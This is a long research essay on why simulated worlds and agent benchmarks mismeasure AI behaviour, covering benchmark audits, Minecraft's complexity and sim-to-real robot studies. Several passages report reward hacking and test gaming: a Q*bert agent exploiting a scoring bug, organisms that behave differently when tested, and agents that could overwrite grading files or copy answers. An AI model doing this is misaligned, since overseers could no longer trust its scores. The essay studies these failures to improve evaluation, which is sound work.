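An old and very simple game can still contain unknown bugs. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network that finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms blinked, and without the game moving on to the second level, the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record for such programs was around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the developers of another version of *Q\*bert* did not know about the bug after decades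 of play. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 runs that differed only in their starting conditions, so a single test run would probably not have revealed the bug.

Agents that start from a language model may need far fewer attempts. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pre-trained model that could reason about earlier rounds and revise its approach. The hider and seeker quickly reached strategies similar to the strategies seen in 2019.

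An exploit can sometimes help designers by exposing a fault they can repair. In an alignment test, it can also show whether an agent will take a shortcut that its owner would reject. The simulated swimmers couldn't show this because they had a score but no owner. To learn about obedience from an exploit, designers need a character who has made clear that the shortcut is unwelcome, and a scoring rule that doesn't reward it.

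The second harm doesn't require an intelligent agent either. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

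### What audits of current benchmarks found

Most test worlds for language-model agents are simulated shops, websites and software tools. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks of this kind and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty grading in seven.

In one of them, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers. About 38 per cent of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the database is the same afterwards. A program that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38 per cent and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35. A village test could easily have the same fault if it checked only that no villager was harmed, because an agent that did nothing would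 pass.

Other faults raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it ran them on too few kinds of input. SWE-Lancer let agents overwrite the files used to grade them, so an agent could score 100 per cent without solving anything. OSWorld used live websites, and when the sites changed, 13 of 46 tasks in one section broke and a leading agent's score was 28 points too low.

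A much larger audit gives some support to the fifth premise. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a language model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The share was 13.2 per cent for mathematics, where most tasks have a definite answer and no environment, and 20.6 per cent for agents that use tools. Experts fully agreed with 73 per cent of a sample of 56 major faults, so the true shares may be lower, although the model also misses some faults. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on two programming benchmarks by almost 10 per cent.

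Benchmarks for safety and alignment had the highest share, 42.2 per cent. About half of their faults were in the grading, which often relies on a language model's judgement or a written list of criteria. A Minecraft-like village would need the same kind of grading to decide whether an agent did what the villagers wanted, so simplifying the landscape would not remove these faults.

Expert screening can leave many faulty tasks in a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later check of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these were faulty, or about 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation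 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review marked 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

By then the best models were passing 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests accepted incomplete solutions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied answers from the projects' records. Auditors disagree about how many tasks are faulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who had separately audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

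Some faults produce believable results and no error message. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined why a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on airline tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. About half of its episodes were therefore recorded as failures without being graded, and the gap closed once they were graded.

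Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked whether simulated tools do what their descriptions promise, and confirmed seven defects among 34 tools. Their clearest case is a simulated hospital system that reports each change to a patient's record as done but never changes the record. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent cannot know about it. If somebody used the same system to test honesty, an agent could sincerely tell a doctor "I have ordered the drug", and a grader who looked at the record would count the statement as a lie.

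Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless only if the agent is told about it. This is a useful rule for crude worlds. A simulated bakery can have bread that never goes stale, as long as the agent is told. Otherwise, an agent that throws away old loaves to protect customers will look wasteful.

### Counting the states of a small world

A small enough world really can have rules without bugs, because a computer can check every situation that could arise in it. Take a board of 5 by 5 squares with one agent, one crate and a door at the edge that is either open or shut. The agent can stand on any of 25 squares and face in any of 4 directions, and the crate can be on any of the other 24 squares. The number of states is therefore

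25 × 4 × 24 × 2 = 4,800.

If the agent has four actions (turn left, turn right, move forward and use the door), there are 19,200 combinations of state and action. A program can try them all in a fraction of a second and check, for example, that the crate never leaves the board and that nobody walks through a shut door.

With *n* squares and *k* distinguishable crates, the number of states is 8 × *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k*). It grows quickly with the size of the board and much faster with the number of objects:

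| Board | 1 crate | 2 crates | 5 crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 4,800 | 110,400 | 1.0 billion |
| 10 × 10 | 79,200 | 7.8 million | 6.9 trillion |
| 20 × 20 | 1.3 million | 508 million | 32 quadrillion |

At a million checks per second, checking every state of the small board with five crates takes a little over an hour, the middle one more than ten months and the large one about 4,000 years. If the five crates are interchangeable, these times fall by a factor of 120, but the large board still takes over 30 years. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every state without listing them, but somebody first has to specify exactly what the rules should guarantee.

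Characters with memories make the problem worse. If a villager watches from outside the original board and remembers the agent's last ten actions, she has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible memories, so the 4,800 states become about 5 billion. A villager who also talks, holds grudges and changes her mind, as the 2023 post requires, is far beyond any such check, whether a person or a language model plays her.

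### Minecraft is not a simple program

A Minecraft world contains a great many blocks, though their large size makes it look simple. If each block could only be stone or air, a cube of 16 by 16 by 16 blocks, a tiny part of the map, would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, a number with 1,234 digits. The real game has hundreds of kinds of block, along with weather, animals, fire and flowing water.

Mojang, the game's developer, keeps a public bug tracker that has received more than 250,000 reports for the main computer version since 2012. Many are repeats or misunderstandings, but players have found plenty of real bugs, including many ways to duplicate items. In a simulated bakery, an agent could use one of these to fill an order for 50 cakes with the ingredients for one.

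Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a bug. Pistons in this version can respond to power in the empty space above them. This began as an accident, but players built machines that depend on it, and Mojang now treats it as intended. A grader would have to decide whether an agent that uses such a quirk is cheating or playing well.

A serious fault may also be unrelated to the game's rules, so checking how blocks behave would not reveal it. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a component that Minecraft and much other software used to record events. On unpatched servers, a chat message could make the machine run an attacker's code, which is the third kind of harm.

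Minecraft also lets players build computers. A material called redstone carries signals like a wire, and a redstone torch goes out when the block it is attached to receives power. The torch therefore turns "on" into "off" and vice versa, and two wires that meet give a signal if either is on. These two operations are enough to build any digital circuit. Players have used them to make calculators and programmable computers, and in 2025 a builder known as sammyuri completed a small language model of about five million parameters inside the game. The model takes hours to reply, even on server software that runs redstone thousands of times faster than normal.

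The 2023 post proposes a Minecraft-like world without computers. Designers would have to remove redstone and anything else that can switch signals, or a capable agent could invent computing. A world that can contain computers is also hard to check in principle, because no general method can determine what every possible program will do without running it.

### How to find bugs before they matter

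Exhaustive checking is the most reliable remedy for bugs in small worlds, and it can also show that a suspicious result is valid. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that seemed too short to do its job. The researchers suspected a bug, but when they tested the program on every possible input, every answer was correct. The program was short because it relied on the order in which the system applied its rules. However, exhaustive checking compares a world only with its written rules. In τ-bench, the rule was that the database must stay the same, and a perfect check would have confirmed that the silent program obeyed it.

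To replay a strange episode and look for its cause, designers must save the exact version of the world, the grader and the agent, along with the random numbers used. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks fully identified a fixed copy of the test environment. But replaying an episode doesn't by itself expose a bug, since a faulty tool gives the same wrong result every time. Designers also need to vary the starting conditions, as the 30 runs of *Q\*bert* show.

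Another remedy is to have a second team rewrite the world from the same description, then feed both versions the same actions and look for differences. This would probably have caught the braking force that rolled over to zero, unless both teams stored the number the same way. It can't catch a mistake in the description itself. An early experiment with simulated creatures rewarded speed over the ground and produced tall ones that fell over. A later researcher used different simulation software and rewarded jumping, which he measured by how far a creature's lowest block rose. He got tall creatures that somersaulted, because his scoring rule also rewarded falling.

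Comparing two versions also depends on trying the right actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in simulated tools to test their checking program, and it missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the program had a rule against the defect but never ran an input that triggered it.

Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did, can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged more tasks with major faults when it was given records of actual runs than when it had only the task files. On average, only 53 per cent of the major faults it found with the records were also flagged as major when it worked from the files alone. But some faults, such as leaked test answers, were easier to see in the files, so it is worth checking both.

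It also matters which transcripts reviewers read. People tend to investigate failures, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that its review of 150 failed runs can't show how often agents passed when they should have failed. In an alignment test, a false pass is the more dangerous error. Reviewers then have to separate three questions that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes: whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether that made the score misleading.

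A transcript can also be wrong. Liu found records that listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them, and in the simulated hospital the record of a run lists each change as successful. At ten minutes each, reading the 10,000 episodes in the earlier cost example would take nearly 1,700 hours. Language models can do much of this reading, but designers then have to check those models for faults as well.

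## Does the look of a world matter to an agent that acts from images?

The second premise of the 2023 post is that the look of a world does not affect whether an agent does what others want. But an agent that acts from images first has to recognise what it is looking at, and a change of appearance can prevent that. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for about a decade, because they often train robots in simulation and then try them in a real room.

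### How a policy comes to depend on irrelevant details

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats an image *o*(*x*, *e*) as depending on properties *x* that matter to the task and properties *e* that don't. In a simulated bakery, *x* might be the position of a baking tray and *e* the colour of the wall tiles. We want a policy that responds only to *x*, but training rewards any policy that acts correctly on the training images. If the tray always stands in front of blue tiles, a policy that reaches towards the blue tiles works as well as one that reaches towards the tray until somebody changes the tiles.

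Moving the camera can cause even more trouble, because it changes almost every pixel. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) explains that many robot policies work from flat colour images and have no information about where the camera is. Such a policy might learn that a tray near the top of the picture calls for a long reach, which is true for only one camera position.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) provided an early measurement of how much variety agents need. It introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels, varying the layout, artwork and enemy positions. Agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and were tested on new ones. Those trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

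In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The figure of 10,000 covers variety in layout as well as appearance, and it applies to small networks trained from scratch. Larger networks generalised better.

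### Domain randomisation

If a policy relies on irrelevant details because they never changed in training, designers can change them on purpose. This is domain randomisation, and the standard early demonstration is by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Other researchers had already flown a small drone with a policy that practised among about 200 textures, most of them realistic. Tobin and colleagues used only unrealistic textures, which a program could generate in any number. They wanted a network to locate an object, such as a cone, on a real table, and proceeded as follows:

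1. They placed the object at random on a simulated table, with up to ten other objects as distractions.
2. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, and varied the number, position and direction of the lights.
3. They moved the simulated camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres and slightly changed its angle and field of view.
4. They rendered the picture with a basic renderer and recorded the object's true position, which the simulator knows exactly.
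5. They repeated this for thousands of pictures, trained the network to predict the position, and then used it with a real camera without any further training.

In the notation above, training minimises the average of *l*(*o*(*x*, *e*), *y*) over many values of *x* and *e*, where *y* is the correct answer and *l* measures the network's error. A network that relies on the colour of the table will be wrong for most values of *e*, so training pushes it towards features that work for all of them, such as the object's shape. The simulated pictures can look unrealistic as long as they vary so widely that the network can treat a real picture as another variation.

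The network's average error on 480 real pictures of eight kinds of object was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using two of the best versions of the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. It also depended on what else the simulation varied. When the researchers left distracting objects out of training, the error on real pictures that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Fixing the simulated camera in place had a smaller effect, raising the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres.

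The network only located objects, while conventional planning software moved the arm, so the experiment did not test a complete policy. Domain randomisation also requires designers to know in advance which details are irrelevant. For example, if a robot must judge whether bread is done by the colour of the crust, randomising that colour will train its network to ignore the evidence it needs.

### A cruder simulation that worked better

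Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that lower fidelity can even improve the results. They trained policies to guide four-legged robots to a given point in an unfamiliar building, using two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, and simulated versions of three robots, the A1, AlienGo and Spot. Once a second, the policy chose how fast the robot should move forwards and sideways and how fast it should turn. The researchers compared two ways of simulating what happened next:

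- With simple motion, the simulator moved the robot directly to where those speeds would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something.
- With full physics, a controller converted the speeds into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator calculated the robot's movement 240 times a second.

The researchers trained each policy for three days on eight graphics chips. In simulated buildings that were new to them, the policies trained with simple motion usually did better, even when tested with full physics. For example, when the A1 had to walk with full physics in iGibson, a policy trained there with simple motion succeeded in 62.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 24.2 per cent for one trained there with full physics.

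The researchers then tried the policies on a real Spot in the furnished lobby of an office building, with 15 runs for each kind of training:

| Training | Success | Actions per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, full physics | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, full physics | About 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, simple motion | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. One is that simulating simple motion is faster, so the policy gets more practice. In a longer comparison with the A1 robot, three days of training with simple motion provided about 500 million steps, while seven days with full physics provided only 50 million. The policy trained with simple motion was 12 percentage points better, even when tested with full physics.

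The other explanation is that policies adapted to errors in the simulated physics. A policy trained with Habitat's full physics succeeded in 49.8 per cent of episodes in Habitat but only 22.3 per cent in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. On the real Spot, policies trained with full physics tended to command low speeds. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated robot could become unstable at high speeds, a problem the real one didn't have.

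A small amount of realism based on measurements still helped. The researchers took up to 6,000 samples of the difference between Spot's actual speed and the speed they had requested, then added similar errors to the simple simulation. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent, and a score for taking short routes rose from about 83 to 89 per cent.

The result has limits. Spot comes with its own walking controller, so the policy didn't have to control the legs. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers requires detailed physics. They also simplified the robot's motion but not the scenery. Both kinds of training used photorealistic scans of real interiors, and the policy received depth images, which record the distance at each pixel but no colour or texture. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some tasks don't need detailed physics, but it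 provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn from Minecraft's graphics.

### What happens when the picture changes

More direct evidence comes from vision-language-action models. These are robot policies that start from a model pre-trained on images and text and then learn to move a robot from recorded demonstrations. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten of them that did well on a set of simulated household tasks and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates of five, in per cent:

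| Policy | Original scene | Camera changed | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

The camera changes included moving the camera to twice its original distance, swinging it around the scene and tilting it by up to ten degrees. The scenes were equally artificial before and after each change, so the policies failed because the pictures differed from those in training, not because they lacked realism. Further training on over 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes raised the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT with a changed camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. More realistic training pictures from the same camera position would probably not have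 helped much.

A second camera on the robot's wrist can hide this weakness, because its close-up view stays much the same when the main camera moves. Three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of tasks with the main camera blacked out. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist camera when it measures how well a policy performs from a new viewpoint.

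Fei and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when they deleted the written instruction. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", its success rate fell almost to zero, and it still tended to go for the soup. It had appeared to follow instructions because each scene had always come with the same instruction. Designers testing obedience in a Minecraft-like village could detect this failure by giving different orders in scenes that look identical, which doesn't require better graphics.

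### Is variety or realism more important?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, compared several kinds of variety in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls, and used no real training data. These are the average success rates across the five tasks:

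| What varied in the simulated training scenes | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its colours or lighting. More realistic rendering also helped, but the gains were marginal beyond a medium setting. Unrealistic gravity, friction and bounce did less harm than poor rendering. This differs from the result of Truong and colleagues, who used realistic scenery in every condition and gave the policy only depth as input.

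Extra training by trial and error can make up for some of the missing variety. When Jin and colleagues gave a version of the policy this training in an unvaried simulation, its success rate on the real robot rose from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent. Varying the scenes during that training raised it to 42.8 per cent.

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) tried different levels of visual variety while teaching a humanoid robot to open doors. A policy trained only with plain grey surfaces opened 5 to 20 per cent of new doors, depending on the type of door. Random solid colours and varied lighting, much as in Tobin and colleagues' method, raised this to between 66 and 70 per cent. Realistic textures with varied lighting raised it to between 81 and 86 per cent. Most of the improvement came with random colours and varied lighting, and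 realistic textures added about 15 percentage points. The test doors appear to have been simulated with realistic textures, which probably favoured the policy trained on such textures.

*DemoFoundry* (2026) gives stronger evidence for realism. It tested two kinds of policy on three tasks with a real robot. Trained on 50 real demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 48.9 and 62.2 per cent of trials. Adding 100 demonstrations with ordinary simulated images barely changed this (47.8 and 63.3 per cent). When a video generator had made the simulated images photorealistic, success rose to 72.2 and 82.2 per cent. *RoboRender* (2026), which also generates photorealistic images, argues that standard domain randomisation produces incoherent pictures that still don't match real materials and light. Tobin and colleagues' success doesn't contradict this, because their network had a simpler job and saw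 tens of thousands of separately randomised scenes.

For driving, realism seems to bring a smaller benefit. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed street scenes from real recordings and used them as extra training data. It measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the reconstructed pixels are closer to the real ones. The threshold was 27 decibels, a typical error of about 4.5 per cent of the brightness range. In each of eight comparisons with equal amounts of data, training on images above the threshold led to better driving scores than training on images below it, by 0.1 to 1.6 points out of 100.

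Policies that trained with the poorer images still scored 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than policies that had no simulated data. But even these images were reconstructions of real streets, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of visual fidelity. Many scenes in the driving test also came from the same kind of reconstruction, which may have favoured policies that had trained on better ones.

Tian and colleagues also compared traffic that reacts to the policy's car with traffic that doesn't. Reactive traffic improved the scores of two versions of the policy by 0.7 and 1.1 points, even though it provided fewer training examples. In this case, making the traffic behave modestly more realistically helped about as much as improving the image quality.

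Other driving researchers have largely given up realistic images. *RAP* (2025) redraws recorded traffic with boxes for vehicles and lines for lanes, and argues that a driving policy needs the right objects in the right places more than photorealism. It achieved leading results on several benchmarks, but it also trained the network to represent drawn and real scenes similarly. *Pictura* (2026) uses flat shapes without textures or lighting so that simulated cars can practise for billions of steps. It keeps thin lane markings visible at low resolution because a driver has to see them.

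Simple rendering saves a smaller share of the total time when the policy is a large network. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has a fast renderer and a slower, more realistic one. It normally uses the slower one because running and training the network takes most of the time.

### When plain visuals are enough

Textures and lighting can't mislead a policy that never receives pixels. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) trained policies for an unmanned ground vehicle in a simulator that reported its exact position and speed. They then tested the policies in a more detailed simulator, where the vehicle's own software had to estimate its position, and finally on the real vehicle. The more detailed simulator was necessary because exact readings are also idealised.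 Similarly, Minecraft's artwork can't affect language-model agents that receive the game as a text list of nearby blocks, but their performance may depend on how complete and accurate the list is.

Plain visuals can also be enough if appearance varied widely while the agent was learning to act. Minecraft suits this kind of training because players can replace the artwork of its blocks without changing the rules. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that designers should also vary the viewpoint and the arrangement of objects. Earlier training on varied pictures is not a reliable substitute for this variety. Vision-language-action models start from models trained on huge numbers of internet images, yet many became dependent on one camera position after learning from a narrow set of demonstrations. An agent released straight from a single blocky world, as the 2023 post proposes, would be at even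 greater risk of this kind of dependence.

The remaining case is a task that doesn't depend on visual detail, such as keeping a car in its lane, where boxes and lines preserve most of what the car needs. But a bakery manager may need to notice that a loaf is burnt, or that an employee who agrees to work late looks exhausted. A Minecraft villager's face never changes, so the game can't test whether an agent would notice the exhaustion. Designers could have the villager say she is exhausted, but then the agent doesn't have to work it out from her appearance. If designers leave such cues in the picture, graders need to check whether the agent recognised them before treating a bad decision as indifference.

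## Does a score in simulation predict what happens in reality?

When developers use simulation to test a robot's policy rather than train it, the policy is already finished, perhaps after training on real data, and they want its simulated score to predict how well it will do in reality. Researchers check whether a simulator has this predictive validity by running the same policies in simulation and in reality and comparing the results.

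### Ranking policies and predicting rates

Suppose that four policies control a robot that puts trays into a bakery oven, and that two simulators give these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 20% |

Simulator X misstates every rate, by between 5 and 35 percentage points, but puts the policies in the right order. Simulator Y is much closer to the real rates but puts B ahead of A. Four measures are useful for describing such results:

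- Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how close the pairs of simulated and real scores lie to a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.
- Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores.
- Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, take all the pairs in which the simulator puts it on the wrong side of another policy, and find the largest difference in real success among them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is the best value.
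- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the simulated and the real rate.

| | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | 20 points | 5.5 points |

A bakery that wants the best policy should use simulator X, because Y would lead it to buy B, which is 20 points worse than A. But if the bakery will accept any policy that succeeds at least half the time, it should use Y, which would correctly pass A and B, while X would lead it to reject all four. Cannell's plan to compare designs for a mind depends mainly on the simulation ranking them correctly, while the 2023 post's plan to release an agent that passes depends on it predicting the actual rate of bad behaviour.

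### Separating visual errors from control errors

Researchers who build simulators for testing robots usually treat errors in appearance and errors in movement as separate problems. For robots that handle objects, this approach goes back to SIMPLER, a set of test environments that Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They borrowed the distinction from research on training in simulation and applied it to testing policies trained on real data.

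The control gap arises when the same command moves the simulated arm differently from the real one. To reduce it, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how much the position and angle of the robot's hand differed from the recording. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the difference was small. To reduce the visual gap, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied textures from real photographs onto those objects.

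"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" argued that a simulator needs to be only "realistic enough" for scores in it to correlate well with real ones, not an exact replica. It found a strong correlation in about 1,500 episodes with two kinds of robot. It also introduced mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly a simulator misranks policies, because the Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, has two weaknesses. *r* is lower when the relationship isn't a straight line, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and it can change drastically by chance when all the policies are about equally good.

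Later tests of SIMPLER have been less favourable. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SIMPLER's scores with published real results for five policies. It reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.60, which means that SIMPLER put two of the ten pairs of policies in the wrong order, if there are no ties. MMRV was 0.064, so the errors mostly involved policies that performed fairly similarly in reality.

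Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, built a simulation to match a real robot's workspace, then reintroduced each gap between the two to measure how much it mattered. They scanned the workspace with a phone and reconstructed it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and can draw it from any angle. They modelled soft objects as masses connected by springs, and tuned the springs to match a video of someone handling the object. The robot had to pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip or push a T-shaped block into position.

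The phone recorded slightly different colours from the robot's own cameras, so the researchers also fitted a formula to convert one set to the other. They then repeated the tests without this colour alignment, and again without the detailed tuning of the physics. The table gives Pearson's *r* between simulated and real success rates. IsaacLab is a general-purpose simulator they used for comparison.

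| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour alignment | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without physics tuning | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | Not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Wrong colours were the biggest problem in the T-block task, because they changed how the robot saw the block and therefore how it pushed it. Poorly tuned physics hardly mattered there, but it was a bigger problem than colour when the robot had to pack a soft toy into a box with its limbs inside. A single realism score would therefore be of little use in choosing a simulator for a particular task.

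The policies in this experiment had learned from only 39 to 60 demonstrations per task, all recorded in one workspace. This probably made them unusually sensitive to colour, and policies trained on randomised visuals might have performed better with the phone's colours. The result shows that visual fidelity can matter a lot when testing a particular policy, but testing a different policy on the same task might require less of it.

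### Comparing three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five vision-language-action policies. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana into a box, as closely as they could between the simulators and a real robot. They then changed the lighting or image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction or the object that the robot had to handle. In total they ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. These are the average results:

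| Simulator | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

A simulator can predict real rankings well under one kind of change and fail under another, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording of the instruction changed (ρ = 1), but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting or image quality changed (ρ = 0).

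The researchers also checked whether policies had the same weaknesses in simulation as in reality. For each policy, they gave the least harmful kind of change a score of 0 and the most harmful a score of 1. On the real robot, the average scores were 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for changed positions, 0.24 for changed wording and 0.01 for changed lighting or image quality. Only REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, changed positions did by far the most harm, so a developer who relied on it might work on improving the wrong skill.

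The paper attributes the differences between simulators mainly to their realism. In support, it reports that replacing the banana in REALM with any of five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber, changed the success rates but not the ranking of the policies. This makes small differences between the tasks a less likely explanation for the results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the three simulators differ in physics software, graphics and much else.

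Chance is also a problem with so few real trials. Under each kind of change, each policy had five trials on each of the nine tasks, or 45 in total. The standard error of a success rate near 50 per cent is then about 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily swap ranks.

Training the policies further on a few simulated demonstrations made the simulator's scores more predictive. With ten demonstrations per task, REALM's ρ rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and its MMRV halved to 0.015. Improvement in the policies doesn't fully explain this, since some did worse on certain tasks. A policy trained without simulated data may fail in the simulator because the setting is unfamiliar, even if it would succeed on a real table. Training on simulated demonstrations reduces this error. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the simulator showed each policy's real weaknesses less accurately than with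 none. The researchers think the policies had begun to fit the simulator too closely.

### Correct rankings with wrong rates

Real examples of simulator X are common. *DREAM* (2026) describes a reconstructed workspace in which three policies ranked in the same order as in reality on two tasks (MMRV = 0; *r* = 0.98 and 0.99). But simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. A perfect ranking of three policies is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because random guessing would produce it one time in six.

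The errors can be much larger. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and the average error in the simulated success rates was 31.4 percentage points. The policy that did better in reality still did better in simulation in eight of the nine. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40 per cent of real trials and 37.5 per cent of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35 per cent of real trials and 73.75 per cent of simulated ones.

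Developers can't correct these errors by adding a fixed number of points, because some simulators overestimate success and others underestimate it. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found that scores in their simulator were slightly too high on three of four tasks. They argue that a policy with a substantial lead in simulation will probably lead in reality too, so the simulator can still identify good candidates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a simulator built on the video generator Veo that underestimated success, although its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with real results. The same overview reports that carefully reconstructing a two-armed robot's workspace cut the average score error from 17.5 to 7.0 points. Developers can also combine simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate the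 real success rate.

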